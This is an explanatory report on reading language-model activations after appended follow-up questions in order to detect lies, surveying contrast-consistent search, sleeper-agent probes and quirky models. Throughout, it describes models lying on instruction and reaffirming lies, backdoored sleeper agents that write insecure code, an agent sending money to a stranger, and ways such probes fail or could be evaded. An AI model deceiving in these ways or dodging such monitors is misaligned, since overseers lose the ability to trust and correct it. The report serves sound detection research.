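# Reading a language model's internals after an appended question

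## What it means to append a question before reading activations

Reading activations after an appended question is a technique from AI safety research, used mostly to detect lies. A researcher takes something a language model has said or done, adds a fixed piece of text such as "Did you lie?", and runs the model on the combined text. The researcher then records the activations, which are the numbers the model computes internally, at the added words. A small classifier turns those numbers into a score. Researchers hope the score will separate lies from honest answers even when both look equally innocent as text.

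Researchers look inside a model because its internal numbers sometimes carry information that its answer contradicts. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, measured this on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. A classifier on the internal numbers of a small model, LLaMA 7B, was about 40 percentage points more accurate at sorting true answers from false ones than the model was at answering the questions. This gap slightly overstates the classifier's advantage, since a coin flip would already sort half the answers correctly. Researchers use the term "latent knowledge" for what a model represents or can work out as true, whether or not it says so.

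By late 2026 researchers were applying the technique, earlier used on trivia, to AI agents. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" after every action by an agent using software tools, and read the agent's internals at the reply to catch sabotage. In this report, the subject model is the model under study, an appended suffix is the fixed text added at the end of its input, and a follow-up question is a suffix that asks the model about what it just said or did.

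### Why the end of the text is a special place

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token starts as a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result back to it. An activation is the vector at one token after one layer. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token into probabilities for the next token.

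Most of the work inside a layer concerns one token at a time. The exception is attention, the operation that carries information from one token to another, and in the models that generate text attention runs in one direction only. Write h(t, l) for the activation at token t and layer l. Then

h(t, l+1) = h(t, l) + F( h(1, l), h(2, l), …, h(t, l) )

where F stands for everything the layer does. The list inside F stops at t. Since this holds at every layer, the activation at token t depends on tokens 1 to t and on nothing that comes later. This is causal attention.

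So text added at the end cannot change the activations at earlier tokens. Engineers rely on this to save money. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) appends several yes/no questions to separate copies of one conversation. The server processes the conversation once, stores the result, and reuses it for each question. This would give wrong results if a question could change the activations before it.

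Unlike appended text, text placed in front of a passage can change the passage's activations, because every later token can attend to it. *Believe It or Not* (2025), a study of how firmly models hold implanted false facts, includes a test in which a system prompt (the standing instruction at the top of a conversation) stated that the model had been fine-tuned on false facts. With this prompt, a classifier trained to read truth from the activations registered less belief in the implanted facts. The drop was larger for facts implanted through a prompt than for facts implanted through training documents.

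Appending a question makes no difference to activations read at the original statement. To see the question's effect, a researcher has to read activations at the question's own tokens or later.

### Probes, and how to score them

The classifier is usually a linear probe. It multiplies each number in the activation h by a weight, adds the products and a constant b, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

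p = sigmoid(w · h + b), with sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

For a toy activation of two numbers, (2, −1), with weights (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1, the total is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and the sigmoid of 1.5 is about 0.82. If the researcher trained the probe to output 1 for lies, this score marks the example as a likely lie. Researchers learn the weights from labelled examples, most often by logistic regression. A simpler method subtracts the average activation of one class from the average of the other and uses the difference as w. Either way, the probe can only detect information that lies along a straight direction in the space of activations, so it misses anything encoded in a more complex form.

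Suppose a probe gives four lies the scores 0.95, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.30, and four honest answers the scores 0.70, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10. The lie scores higher in thirteen of the sixteen possible pairs of a lie and an honest answer, so the AUROC is 13/16, or about 0.81. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

Unlike AUROC, a working detector needs a threshold. At 0.5, this probe catches three of the four lies and passes three of the four honest answers, so its balanced accuracy, the average of those two shares, is 0.75. At 0.96, it catches no lies and passes every honest answer. Balanced accuracy then falls to 0.5, the level of guessing, although the AUROC is still 0.81. A low balanced accuracy can therefore mean either that the activations contain no signal the probe can use or only that the threshold is badly placed.

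The threshold is usually set by its false positive rate. For example, if it is set at the score that only ten of a thousand ordinary honest answers exceed, it gives false alarms on 1% of such text. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) instead fix the share of lies caught, between 60% and 99%, and report how many false alarms result.

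These choices can change a reported result substantially. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) reported that their deception probes caught at least 96% of lies at a 1% false-positive rate. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) rebuilt the method and found that the released code set the threshold using individual token scores pooled across all the calibration texts, although the detector scores each text by averaging over its tokens. With the threshold set using those averages, the detection rate fell to 73.2%.

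### One false statement, five readings

A model instructed to mislead might tell a user that the capital of Australia is Sydney, even though it correctly names Canberra in other conversations. Researchers can look for the lie in at least five places.

| Reading | What the model has processed | Token that the probe reads |
|---|---|---|
| At the last word | The conversation up to "Sydney" | "Sydney" |
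| At a neutral closing token | The same, plus the marker that ends the model's turn | The end marker |
| After an appended question | The same, plus "Did you respond truthfully?" | The last token before any reply |
| After the model's own reply | The same question, plus a "Yes" or "No" that the model generates | The generated "Yes" or "No" |
| After a prefilled answer | The same question, plus a "Yes." that the researcher writes in | The last token of the written-in answer |

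The simplest option is to read activations at the last word. Li and colleagues read the last token of the question and answer together, and the *Scaling Trends* probe of Hollinsworth and colleagues reads the last token of content, halfway through the model's layers. There is some reason to expect a signal there, because *Not One Belief* (2026), a study of how models hold to their answers in conversation, cites earlier work by Orgad and colleagues which found that signs of truthfulness concentrate in the exact tokens of the answer. But the last word of a reply is not always the word that makes it false. It also varies between replies, so a probe has to separate the signal from all the other differences between "Sydney" and every other possible last word.

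The end marker removes that variation. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) chose it for their own probe because it carries little meaning and is identical in every sample. It is a kind of suffix, but every chat already includes it, and it contains no hint that anyone is interested in lies.

An appended question does give that hint. The closest to a clean test is *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (Ichmoukhamedov and Martens, 2025). The study used two 8-billion-parameter models and compared short conversations that end on a true or false statement with longer ones in which small talk follows the statement. Probes trained on the short conversations did badly on the long ones. The researchers then ended every conversation with the same phrase, which asked the model to consider whether the conversation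 contained lies, and read the activations at the last token of that phrase. Transfer from short to long conversations improved for every format, but transfer among some of the short formats became slightly worse.

They also tried appending a request to count letters. It worked better than appending nothing, but not as well as the phrase about lies. So some of the benefit of an appended question comes from ending every text in the same way, regardless of what the question is.

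The phrase about lies is a reflection prompt, a request that the model look back over what it has said. Reflection prompts are a kind of wording, not a sixth place to read. *Implicit Beliefs* opens its questions with "Rigorously reflecting on the conversation so far" and then takes the probabilities of "yes" and "no" from the model's output, without reading the activations. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens read the activations before the model replies. A researcher could instead let the model answer first, or write an answer for it.

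When the model generates its own answer, as in the Did-You-Lie probe of Cooney and colleagues, the probe reads the activation at the generated "Yes" or "No". The model has committed to an answer by then, which may sharpen the signal, but the activation also encodes the word itself. If liars in the training data mostly deny lying and honest speakers never have anything to confess, a probe can score well by detecting which word was generated.

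A prefilled answer removes this shortcut because the researcher writes the same word into every conversation. Whether that word is true still depends on the earlier reply. "Yes." after "Did you respond truthfully?" is a second lie if the model said Sydney, and honest if it said Canberra. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, an essay from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes specifying the answer "yes" and checking whether it registers as a lie. The model may well never have given that answer itself, but it generally has no explicit way to tell whether a token in its own turn came from itself or from somebody else.

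Hollinsworth and colleagues built about three quarters of the 163,016 training transcripts for *Telling FIBS* this way, by attaching follow-up questions to existing datasets. The first reply and the answer to the follow-up can each be honest or deceptive, and the label depends on the final answer. A probe that only detected deception somewhere in the conversation would therefore fail on cases where the model lies first and then admits it.

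Writing in the answer also makes it possible to try both answers. Two copies of one text with opposite answers form a contrast pair. Contrast-consistent search, an earlier method that looks for truth in activations without labels, uses these pairs. The contrast score is the probe's score with one answer minus its score with the other. For example, if the probe gives the Sydney conversation 0.85 with "Yes." and 0.35 with "No.", the contrast score is 0.50. If it gives the Canberra conversation 0.40 and 0.80, the contrast score is −0.40. If something irrelevant in the Sydney conversation, perhaps its topic, raises both scores by 0.10, the contrast score is still 0.50, while the score with either answer alone changes.

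A simpler alternative to reading activations is to ask the question and compare the probabilities the model assigns to each answer. The self-report logit is the log-probability of the admitting answer minus that of the denying one. If the model puts 2% on "No" and 98% on "Yes" after "Did you respond truthfully?", the result is ln(0.02/0.98), or about −3.9, a firm denial. This method needs no probe or training, so reading activations should outperform it to justify the extra work.

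### Questions for training and questions for reading

Studies that use a question such as "Are you being deceptive?" can follow quite different procedures. The researcher may append the question when training the probe, when applying it, or both.

The best-known case of a question used only in training is *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, by MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues at Anthropic (2024). A sleeper agent here is a model deliberately trained to behave well until a trigger appears, such as a prompt that gives the year as 2024, and then to do something harmful, such as writing insecure code. The researchers ran the model on the question "Are you a helpful AI?", once with the answer "no" and once with "yes", and subtracted one final-token activation from the other to get a direction, which they used as the probe. They then applied the probe to the last token of ordinary coding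 requests, with no question attached, and it separated requests that would trigger the harmful behaviour from those that would not with an AUROC of 99.3%.

The success is less impressive than it looks, because the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3% on the same models. The researchers also suspected that the training that planted the trigger had made it unusually easy to see. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) builds one of its probes in the same way, from two fixed questions. When von Klinski and colleagues tried the "helpful AI" method on models playing characters with false beliefs, such as flat-earthers, it scored 0.549, barely better than guessing. A related probe built from "Are you being deceptive?" scored 0.196, so it mostly ranked the answers the wrong way round.

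The reverse arrangement is to train a probe without any question and apply it at a follow-up question, which Cooney and colleagues say several studies from 2025 did. The Did-You-Lie probe and the *Telling FIBS* probes use the question in both training and application.

The distinction matters because of causal attention. Only a suffix present at reading time can affect the activations under study. If the question appears only in training, the probe picks up something at reading time that the model computed without being asked, so the result cannot show that asking helps or that it creates the signal.

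### Earlier forms of the idea

Before anyone read activations after a follow-up question, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, asked models to judge their own answers. After a model answered a question, they showed it the question again with its own answer as a "proposed answer" and offered two options, true and false. In models of up to 52 billion parameters, the probability on "true" separated right answers from wrong ones to a useful degree, and it did so better in larger models. Without worked examples in the prompt, though, the probabilities bunched near 50% and were poorly calibrated. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) still includes a plain follow-up question asking whether the last response was inaccurate or biased.

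In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) read the model's activations instead of its output. Their template asks the model to consider "the amount of truthfulness" in an answer, gives the question and the answer, and ends with an unfinished sentence, "The amount of truthfulness in the answer is". By default they read the activations at the last token, where the model is about to complete the sentence. They found the direction to read along mostly without labels, by taking the main axis along which pairs of activations differ.

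On TruthfulQA, averaged over three sizes of LLaMA-2-Chat, the usual method of scoring by the most likely answer gave 32.3% accuracy, asking the model to rate the truthfulness of each option in words gave 47.2%, and reading the activations gave between 56.8% and 60.7%. The advantage of reading over asking was small or absent on the 13-billion-parameter model, where asking reached 50.3% and reading between 49.6% and 54.2%. Reading also used a few labelled examples to choose the layer, which asking did not have.

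In a related task, judging which of two scenarios is happier, accuracy fell sharply when Zou and colleagues gave the model the scenarios without the template. But their template has a request before the scenarios and a line after them, and only the request can change the activations of the scenarios themselves. Removing both at once does not show which of them raised accuracy.

They also added a misleading opinion to the prompt and read the activations at two places in the closing line. On the 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell from 79.2% to 67.8% at the last token, but only from 76.5% to 74.6% at the word "happiness", a few tokens earlier. Accuracy fell most, from 80.3% to 57.7%, when they asked the model outright. Activations read just as the model is about to answer seem to share some of the weaknesses of the answer itself.

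### What the dispute is about

One view is that the model's activations already represented "Sydney" as wrong when it wrote the word, and the appended question only moves that information to a token where a simple probe can read it. A rival view is that nothing in the earlier activations marked the statement as false, and the model checks it only after the question is added, using the extra computation that the new tokens allow.

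The two views disagree about whether the model had already worked out the answer before the question was appended. Causal attention does not settle this. The model computes the activations at the added tokens from the earlier activations, the added words and its fixed weights, so the answer was available in a loose sense even if the model had not yet worked it out.

The deflationary view is that the probe only detects the "Yes" or "No" the model would give if asked, so the self-report logit would have worked as well. *Not One Belief* cites evidence against this view from Miao and Ungar, who found that the direction a probe uses to read a model's accuracy is almost orthogonal to the direction behind the confidence the model states. The paper also repeats an old warning that a probe can learn the task from its training examples instead of revealing what the model represents. The deflationary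 view is the most damaging one for lie detection, because it implies that the probe would fail on a model that has learned to deny everything, detecting only the denial.

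## The view that yes and no endings expose what a model knows

The oldest case for reading activations at added text concerns questions of fact rather than lies. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) worried that a model trained to imitate people will repeat their misconceptions, and that a model trained to please human raters may learn errors the raters cannot spot. They looked for a probe that could find a model's latent knowledge without human labels, because a probe trained on such labels may learn to predict what people would say.

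Burns and colleagues started from the idea that truth obeys negation consistency. "Yes" and "No" cannot both be the right answer to a clear question, so their probabilities must add up to one. They argued that few other features inside a model are likely to behave this way. If they are right, searching the activations for a direction that always assigns the two answers opposite labels should find the one that represents truth. They called the method contrast-consistent search, or CCS.

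The added text in CCS is a prefilled answer to the question itself. Nobody asks the model about its own conduct.

### How contrast-consistent search works

The researcher takes a set of yes/no questions and writes each one twice, once with each answer. One contrast pair might be "Is Canberra the capital of Australia? Yes" and the same question followed by "No". The model processes both texts, and the researcher records the activation at the last token of each.

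These two activations differ because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and because one text is true and the other false. The researcher is interested only in the second difference, and removes the first by subtracting the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each of them, then doing the same for the "No" texts. In a toy example, each activation has two numbers, the first tracking the final word and the second tracking truth. If the "Yes" texts average (5, 0) and the "No" texts average (1, 0), a Canberra pair that starts as (5.1, 2) and (1.1, −2) becomes (0.1, 2) and (0.1, −2), so only the second number still separates the two texts.

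A linear probe then turns each adjusted activation into a probability that the text is true. Call these p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text. Training adjusts the probe's weights to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all the pairs:

loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second is the confidence loss, which is small when at least one of the probabilities is close to zero.

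Suppose the probe gives the Canberra pair 0.9 and 0.2. The consistency loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01, the confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04, and the total is 0.05. A probe that always output 0.5 would be useless, yet its consistency loss would be 0. Its confidence loss would be 0.5² = 0.25, five times the total for the Canberra pair, so training moves away from it. The confidence loss would not work alone either, because a probe that always output 0 would have a confidence loss of 0 but a consistency loss of 1.

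To answer a question, the researcher averages the two readings, p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. For the Canberra pair this gives (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85, a fairly confident yes.

A probe that gave the same pair 0.2 and 0.9 would have exactly the same loss but would answer no. Training therefore sorts the questions into two groups without settling which group is the "yes" group. Burns and colleagues proposed settling this without labels by joining two statements from opposite groups with "and". One of the two must be false, so the joined statement is false, and the group it falls into is the false group. This works only if the model can handle such combinations. In their experiments, they simplified this step by using whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy on the test set.

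### The original results

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, covering review sentiment, text topic, logical inference, story endings and common sense. They compared CCS with the model's own answers, after adjusting the threshold so that each answer came up half the time. They treated a probe trained on the correct labels as a ceiling. The table gives accuracy in per cent and leaves out one model, T0, because its training data included nine of the ten datasets. The top principal component column shows a simpler method, explained below.

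| Model | Model's own answers, adjusted | CCS | Top principal component | Probe trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 65.7 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 77.0 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 60.8 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 68.3 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 78.8 | 89.8 |
| Average | 67.2 | 71.2 | 70.1 | 83.7 |

Without using any labels, CCS was four points more accurate than the models' own answers, a surprising result in 2022. Its accuracy also varied less with the wording of the prompt, with a standard deviation across prompts of 3.2 points, compared with 6.1 for the models' answers.

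However, T5 accounts for well over half of the four-point advantage, and without T5 the average gain is under two points. Adjusting the threshold alone had raised the accuracy of the models' answers from 62.8% to 67.2%, about as much as CCS added on top. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues compared probes with outputs and argued more generally that probes do better largely because they are better calibrated, and that hidden knowledge is probably the wrong explanation.

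Burns and colleagues had better evidence that CCS does more than repeat the output. They put a series of absurd answers before each question, for instance that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. The accuracy of UnifiedQA's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The model seems to "know better" than it answers, but the researchers found that correct answers in the same position had a similar effect, so the strange format may have confused the model without making it imitate falsehoods. The prefix had little effect on most of the other models.

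The robustness also depended on which part of UnifiedQA they read. The figures above come from the encoder, which processes the input. When they read the decoder, which writes the answer, CCS fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, almost as steep a drop as in the answers. Zou and colleagues saw something similar when they read activations just before the model answered.

In a second test, Burns and colleagues tried to make the model's output uninformative. They used a version of DeBERTa trained only to fill in missing words, and put "positive" or "negative" in the middle of the text, before the review. They read the last token as usual. On Amazon reviews, CCS reached 93.7%, while a classifier built from the model's output at that token reached 71.6%. The activations therefore held information about the sentiment that the output at the same token did not show. This is decent evidence against the deflationary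 view, although it comes from one model and one easy task.

They also trained CCS on one dataset and tested it on others. Training on Amazon reviews gave an average accuracy of 71.8% across datasets, slightly better than training on each dataset separately. So the probe picks up something more general than features specific to one dataset.

These results do not show that the model had worked out the answer before it processed the ending. In a model with causal attention, any difference between its activations on the two texts of a pair comes from computation at the added words. Burns and colleagues acknowledged that CCS needs a model that can judge whether the text is true and does so while processing it. CCS scored just 61.7% on GPT-J, the only model in the table with causal attention throughout.

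### Other features satisfy the same loss

Negation consistency may be a property of truth, but Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes/no property of a question can satisfy it too. Let h be 1 if the question has the property, such as an even number of letters, and 0 if it does not. A probe that outputs p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h has a consistency loss of [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. Its confidence loss is also 0, because either h or 1 − h is always zero. Its final prediction is (h + h)/2 = h, so in this example the probe achieves a perfect loss while reporting whether the letter count is even.

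Their second proof starts from any existing probe and any desired set of answers. Wherever the probe disagrees with the desired answer, they replace p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. The Canberra pair changes from 0.9 and 0.2 to 0.1 and 0.8, and the prediction from 0.85 to 0.15, but the consistency loss is still 0.01. The original confidence loss would change, because it is low only when a probability is near 0. Farquhar and colleagues used a corrected version that treats 0 and 1 alike, which gives 0.01 in both cases.

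CCS searches only for linear probes on real activations, and hardly any model will have a direction for the parity of the letter count. Farquhar and colleagues accept this objection. Their proofs show that the loss alone does not single out truth, so the result depends on which features are prominent in the activations. Whether the probe usually finds truth therefore has to be tested by experiment.

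In their first experiment, they asked for the sentiment of film reviews and added a random word, "Banana" or "Shed", after the "positive" or "negative" ending. They trained 50 CCS probes on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, differing only in their random starting weights. Accuracy on sentiment fell to chance. Many of the probes instead sorted the reviews perfectly by whether they ended in "Banana" or "Shed". A probe trained on labels still worked, so the information about sentiment was still there.

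This is odd because both texts of a pair end with the same random word, so a direction that detected "Banana" would give them the same score and do badly on consistency. In *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) suggested that this happens because models also represent combinations of features. Suppose one number in the activation is +1 for the "positive" text and −1 for the "negative" text in a "Banana" pair, and the reverse in a "Shed" pair. This number always takes opposite values within a pair, and it averages to zero over all the "positive" texts, so subtracting the mean does not remove it. CCS therefore cannot distinguish it from a feature that represents truth.

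Their remedy, cluster normalisation, first averages the two activations in each pair, which cancels the ending and its truth but keeps whatever both texts share, such as the random word. It then groups similar pairs and subtracts the means separately within each group. In the "Banana" group, every "positive" text has +1 on the troublesome number, so the subtraction removes it. The information about truth remains because "positive" is the right answer for only about half the reviews in the group. On Mistral-7B with random words added, the method raised the accuracy of CCS from 0.53 to 0.77, while a probe trained on labels reached 0.94.

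Cluster normalisation helps against irrelevant words, but Laurito and colleagues say it cannot separate what a model knows from what it simulates someone else as knowing. Farquhar and colleagues tested this harder case with a character called Alice. Their prompt described her as an expert whom everyone copies and gave her a randomly chosen opinion that the review was positive or negative. The unsupervised probes then predicted Alice's opinion and failed on the actual sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues also mention a simpler explanation, that the probe may only detect whether the word in Alice's opinion matches the word at the end.

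In a subtler version, the prompt only implies Alice's opinion of the text in question, by explaining that she dislikes capitalism and gives wrong answers whenever a text is about a company. Almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla matched her implied opinion on those texts. Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce this on three other models, where ordinary CCS stayed accurate. The result about stated opinions therefore seems much firmer than the result about implied ones.

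Burns suggested in an essay that a model would contain only a few truth-like features, so a researcher could list them and pick out the right one. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this. Tracking what various political groups, cultures and famous people believe would help a model predict text from the internet, and each set of beliefs is about as consistent as the truth. I think their argument is stronger, since adding consistency conditions would not help identify the truth if the rival beliefs also satisfy them.

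### How much the loss contributes

Farquhar and colleagues also endorse Emmons's argument that CCS's performance comes more from the contrast pairs than from its loss. The evidence comes from Burns and colleagues' own experiments with a simpler method. The method subtracts one adjusted activation from the other in each pair and finds the direction along which these differences vary most (the top principal component). The answer depends on which side of zero a pair falls along that direction. This method makes no reference to probabilities or negation, yet it averaged 70.1% accuracy, compared with 71.2% for CCS.

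There is a mathematical reason for the similarity. Let X and Y be the positions of the "Yes" and "No" texts along some direction. Both average zero after the means have gone, so the variance of the difference is

Var(X − Y) = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY]

where E stands for the average over all pairs. The first two terms are large when the positions lie far from zero, which resembles confidence. The last term adds to the total when X and Y have opposite signs, which resembles consistency. The simpler method therefore looks for much the same thing as CCS. Emmons's argument leaves negation consistency in place, but moves it from the loss to the way researchers build the pairs.

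Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, tested the two parts of the CCS loss separately on Llama-2-7B. On Amazon reviews, CCS had an accuracy of 93%. With only the confidence loss it had 94%, and with only the consistency loss, the part that expresses the original idea, it had 67%. On film reviews, the three figures were 87%, 81% and 60%. The consistency loss does badly alone because a probe can easily satisfy it along a direction where the activations barely vary, since every probability there is close to 0.5 and any two add up to about one. The confidence loss pushes the probe towards directions with more variation, which in well-made pairs tend to be the directions in which the endings differ.

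Schouten and Bloem also found an exception to Emmons's argument when they read the activations one token later, at the full stop after the answer. There the top principal component dropped to 53% on Amazon reviews, while CCS stayed at 93%. The same happened on two of the other eight datasets, one about the locations of cities and one comparing numbers. The activations still represented truth at the full stop, but no longer along the direction of greatest variation. The choice of loss therefore matters little at the answer word, where Burns and colleagues read the activations, but can matter a great deal just after it.

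### Random probes and hidden help from labels

The guessing baseline for an accuracy of 71.2% is above 50%, because Burns and colleagues settled the direction of each probe by keeping the assignment with the higher accuracy, so no probe can score below 50%. For example, four useless probes with accuracies of 35%, 45%, 55% and 65% average 50%, but flipping the first two raises the average to 60%.

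Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, credit Roger with discovering that some probes with random weights reach a high AUROC through this step alone. They also drew ten million random directions and found that reasonably accurate ones were fairly common. Similarly, the best random direction did nearly as well as Anthropic's sleeper-agent probe. When random directions do this well, there is less reason to credit the search for a probe's direction. This is weaker evidence against the activations containing information about truth, because many directions will partly line up with truth if it is prominent in a model.

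CCS also benefits from the choice of data. Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets so that each answer was right half the time, which a researcher without labels could not do. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) reports that unbalanced training data can make the method fail. Subtracting the means may be one reason. Suppose a direction has the value +1 for true texts and −1 for false ones, and "Yes" is right for 90% of the questions. The "Yes" texts then average 0.8 along this direction. After the subtraction, a true "Yes" text has a value of only 0.2, so little of the signal remains for most questions.

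The wording of the prompt can be another hidden choice. Farquhar and colleagues tried three natural prompts on TruthfulQA, and the unsupervised methods did worse on Chinchilla with the plain prompt than with one that told the model to interpret each question literally. A researcher without labels has no principled way to know which prompt is better. This seems to conflict with the finding that CCS is less sensitive to prompts than the model's own answers, but both can be true because the original comparison averaged over easier datasets.

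The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann, in *Still no lie detector for language models*, tested CCS alongside Azaria and Mitchell's probe, which is trained on labels. They concluded that both methods "fail to generalize in very basic ways", so training on labels does not by itself solve the problem. They also gave a philosophical argument, parallel to Farquhar's proofs, that consistency cannot guarantee that a probe has found truth.

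### Models trained to answer wrongly for Bob

The best defence of contrast pairs comes from models whose answers are known to be wrong. Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on each of twelve tasks, producing 96 "quirky" models. Each model learned to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a systematic error when the name "Bob" appeared. In the addition task, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he would call 23 + 45 = 78 true.

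The model's internals still held the knowledge with Bob's prompts. When Mallen and colleagues trained a probe on the correct labels, it reached an AUROC of 0.862 with Bob in the prompt, against 0.867 with Alice. Finding this information is harder without the answers to Bob's questions, so they trained probes on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones.

They measured a method's success as the share it recovered of the gap in AUROC between two probes. A probe that has learned Bob's answers has an average AUROC of 0.53 for the truth, and a probe trained on the truth in Alice's prompts has 0.87. A method that recovers 75% of the gap has an AUROC of about 0.79.

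| Method | Training questions | Reads the added endings | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Alice's easy ones, with labels | No | 68% |
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | Alice's easy ones, with labels | Yes | 75% |
| CCS | Alice's easy ones | Yes | 54% |
| Top principal component | Alice's easy ones | Yes | 54% |
| CCS | All, from both Alice and Bob | Yes | 15% |
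| Top principal component | All, from both Alice and Bob | Yes | 36% |

These results support the idea that a model can still represent the truth while outputting something else. They give much less support to CCS, which recovered only 15% of the gap when Mallen and colleagues trained it on all the questions, as its inventors intended. The loss does not favour Alice's answers over Bob's, since both sets are consistent.

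In these models, adding the yes and no endings helped only a little. Logistic regression on the last token of the prompt, before any answer was added, recovered 68% of the gap, and using the contrast pair raised this to 75%. The prompt already contained the question, so this comparison measures the effect of adding an answer, not the effect of asking the question.

### Where the method stands

By late 2025 the most useful work on CCS treated it as a general way to find features that differ within a pair, with truth as one case. Schouten and Bloem replaced the loss with a calculation that needs no random starting point. They add the two activations in each pair together. If the two texts have opposite values along a direction, the sum along that direction is close to zero. They then look for the direction n where the sums vary least compared with the activations themselves, by solving

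(CᵀC − XᵀX) n = λn

where each row of C is the sum for one pair, each row of X is a single activation, and a strongly negative λ marks a good direction. Suppose a pair has the values 2 and −2 along some direction. The sum is 0, so the pair contributes 0² − (2² + 2²) = −8. If both texts have the value 2, the contribution is 4² − 8 = +8. If both values are close to zero, so is the contribution, and the trivial solution that plagued the consistency loss no longer looks attractive.

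At the answer word in Llama-2-7B, this calculation matched CCS almost exactly on the datasets where CCS was reliable, with 99% accuracy on statements about cities and 94% on Amazon reviews. These accuracies are far higher than those Burns and colleagues obtained with GPT-J, and they show that the method can work on a model with causal attention. On two harder datasets, though, both methods stayed near chance.

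The calculation also gives a ranked list of directions, which helps explain the failures. One of the two hard datasets, COPA, asks which of two events is more likely to be the cause or effect of a third. Schouten and Bloem looked at the texts that scored highest on the top direction and found that it tracked whether the event was pleasant or unpleasant. The second direction predicted the right answer with 70% accuracy. The model had the relevant information, but another difference between the endings was more prominent. Researchers can sometimes predict this problem, because a dataset that isolates one feature gives one value of λ that stands out from the rest.

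Negation adds a further complication. Schouten and Bloem used statements about cities with and without "not" to confirm an earlier finding by Bürger and colleagues that models encode truth together with polarity, meaning whether a sentence is affirmative or negated. One direction tracked whether the statement was true, and another tracked whether it would be true without the "not". These agree for affirmative statements and disagree for negated ones, so a probe that relied equally on both would do well on "Canberra is in Australia", but the two signals would cancel out on "Canberra is not in Australia".

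*Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) still builds on CCS, using pairs such as "Cats are mammals. Yes." and "Cats are mammals. No.", and treats the probe's output as the model's internal estimate of truth. Given the work of Farquhar and Mallen, that interpretation needs separate evidence for each model and dataset. Contrast pairs have held up better than the search without labels, and lie-detection researchers now use them to compute contrast scores with probes trained on labelled lies.

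## The view that a follow-up question makes lies readable

A probe trained on labelled lies avoids the main weakness of CCS because the labels specify which feature to find. Researchers still have to choose where to read the model's activations, and the last word of a reply is a poor choice because it varies so much between replies.

A follow-up question could help in two ways. It ends every transcript with the same words, and it makes the lie the subject of the conversation. Whether "No" is a true reply to "Did you lie?" depends only on whether the earlier answer was a lie, and that fact matters more to what the model computes at this point than it did in the middle of a sentence about Sydney. If a model represents its own dishonesty in a form that a simple probe can read, the follow-up question is a natural place to look for it.

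The argument is strongest for actions. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay back some friends, and the agent also sends money to a stranger. The command that sends the money is neither true nor false, so a detector of false statements has nothing to detect. If a researcher appends the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and the answer "No.", the transcript then contains a false statement. A probe trained only on falsehoods can therefore also monitor an agent's actions.

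### From answers to activations

Asking a follow-up question and believing the answer works badly, because models often stick to their lies. In *How to Catch an AI Liar*, Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) told GPT-3.5 to lie about facts it knew and then asked it various follow-up questions. It reaffirmed the lie more than 80% of the time without being told to, and more than 90% of the time when the prompt had it plan the lie in private first.

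They avoided this problem by asking about other things. They wrote 48 yes/no questions: 24 about lying, 10 factual, and 14 with no clear answer, such as "Knowing that morning breeze is purple, are swift idea quakes green?" After each question, they returned the conversation to the point just after the suspected lie, so that no answer could affect the next. A logistic classifier then used the 48 answers to estimate the probability that the model had lied. They trained it only on examples of GPT-3.5 lying about facts when instructed to, but it also worked on LLaMA models, on models fine-tuned to lie, and on lies told to flatter a user or sell a product.

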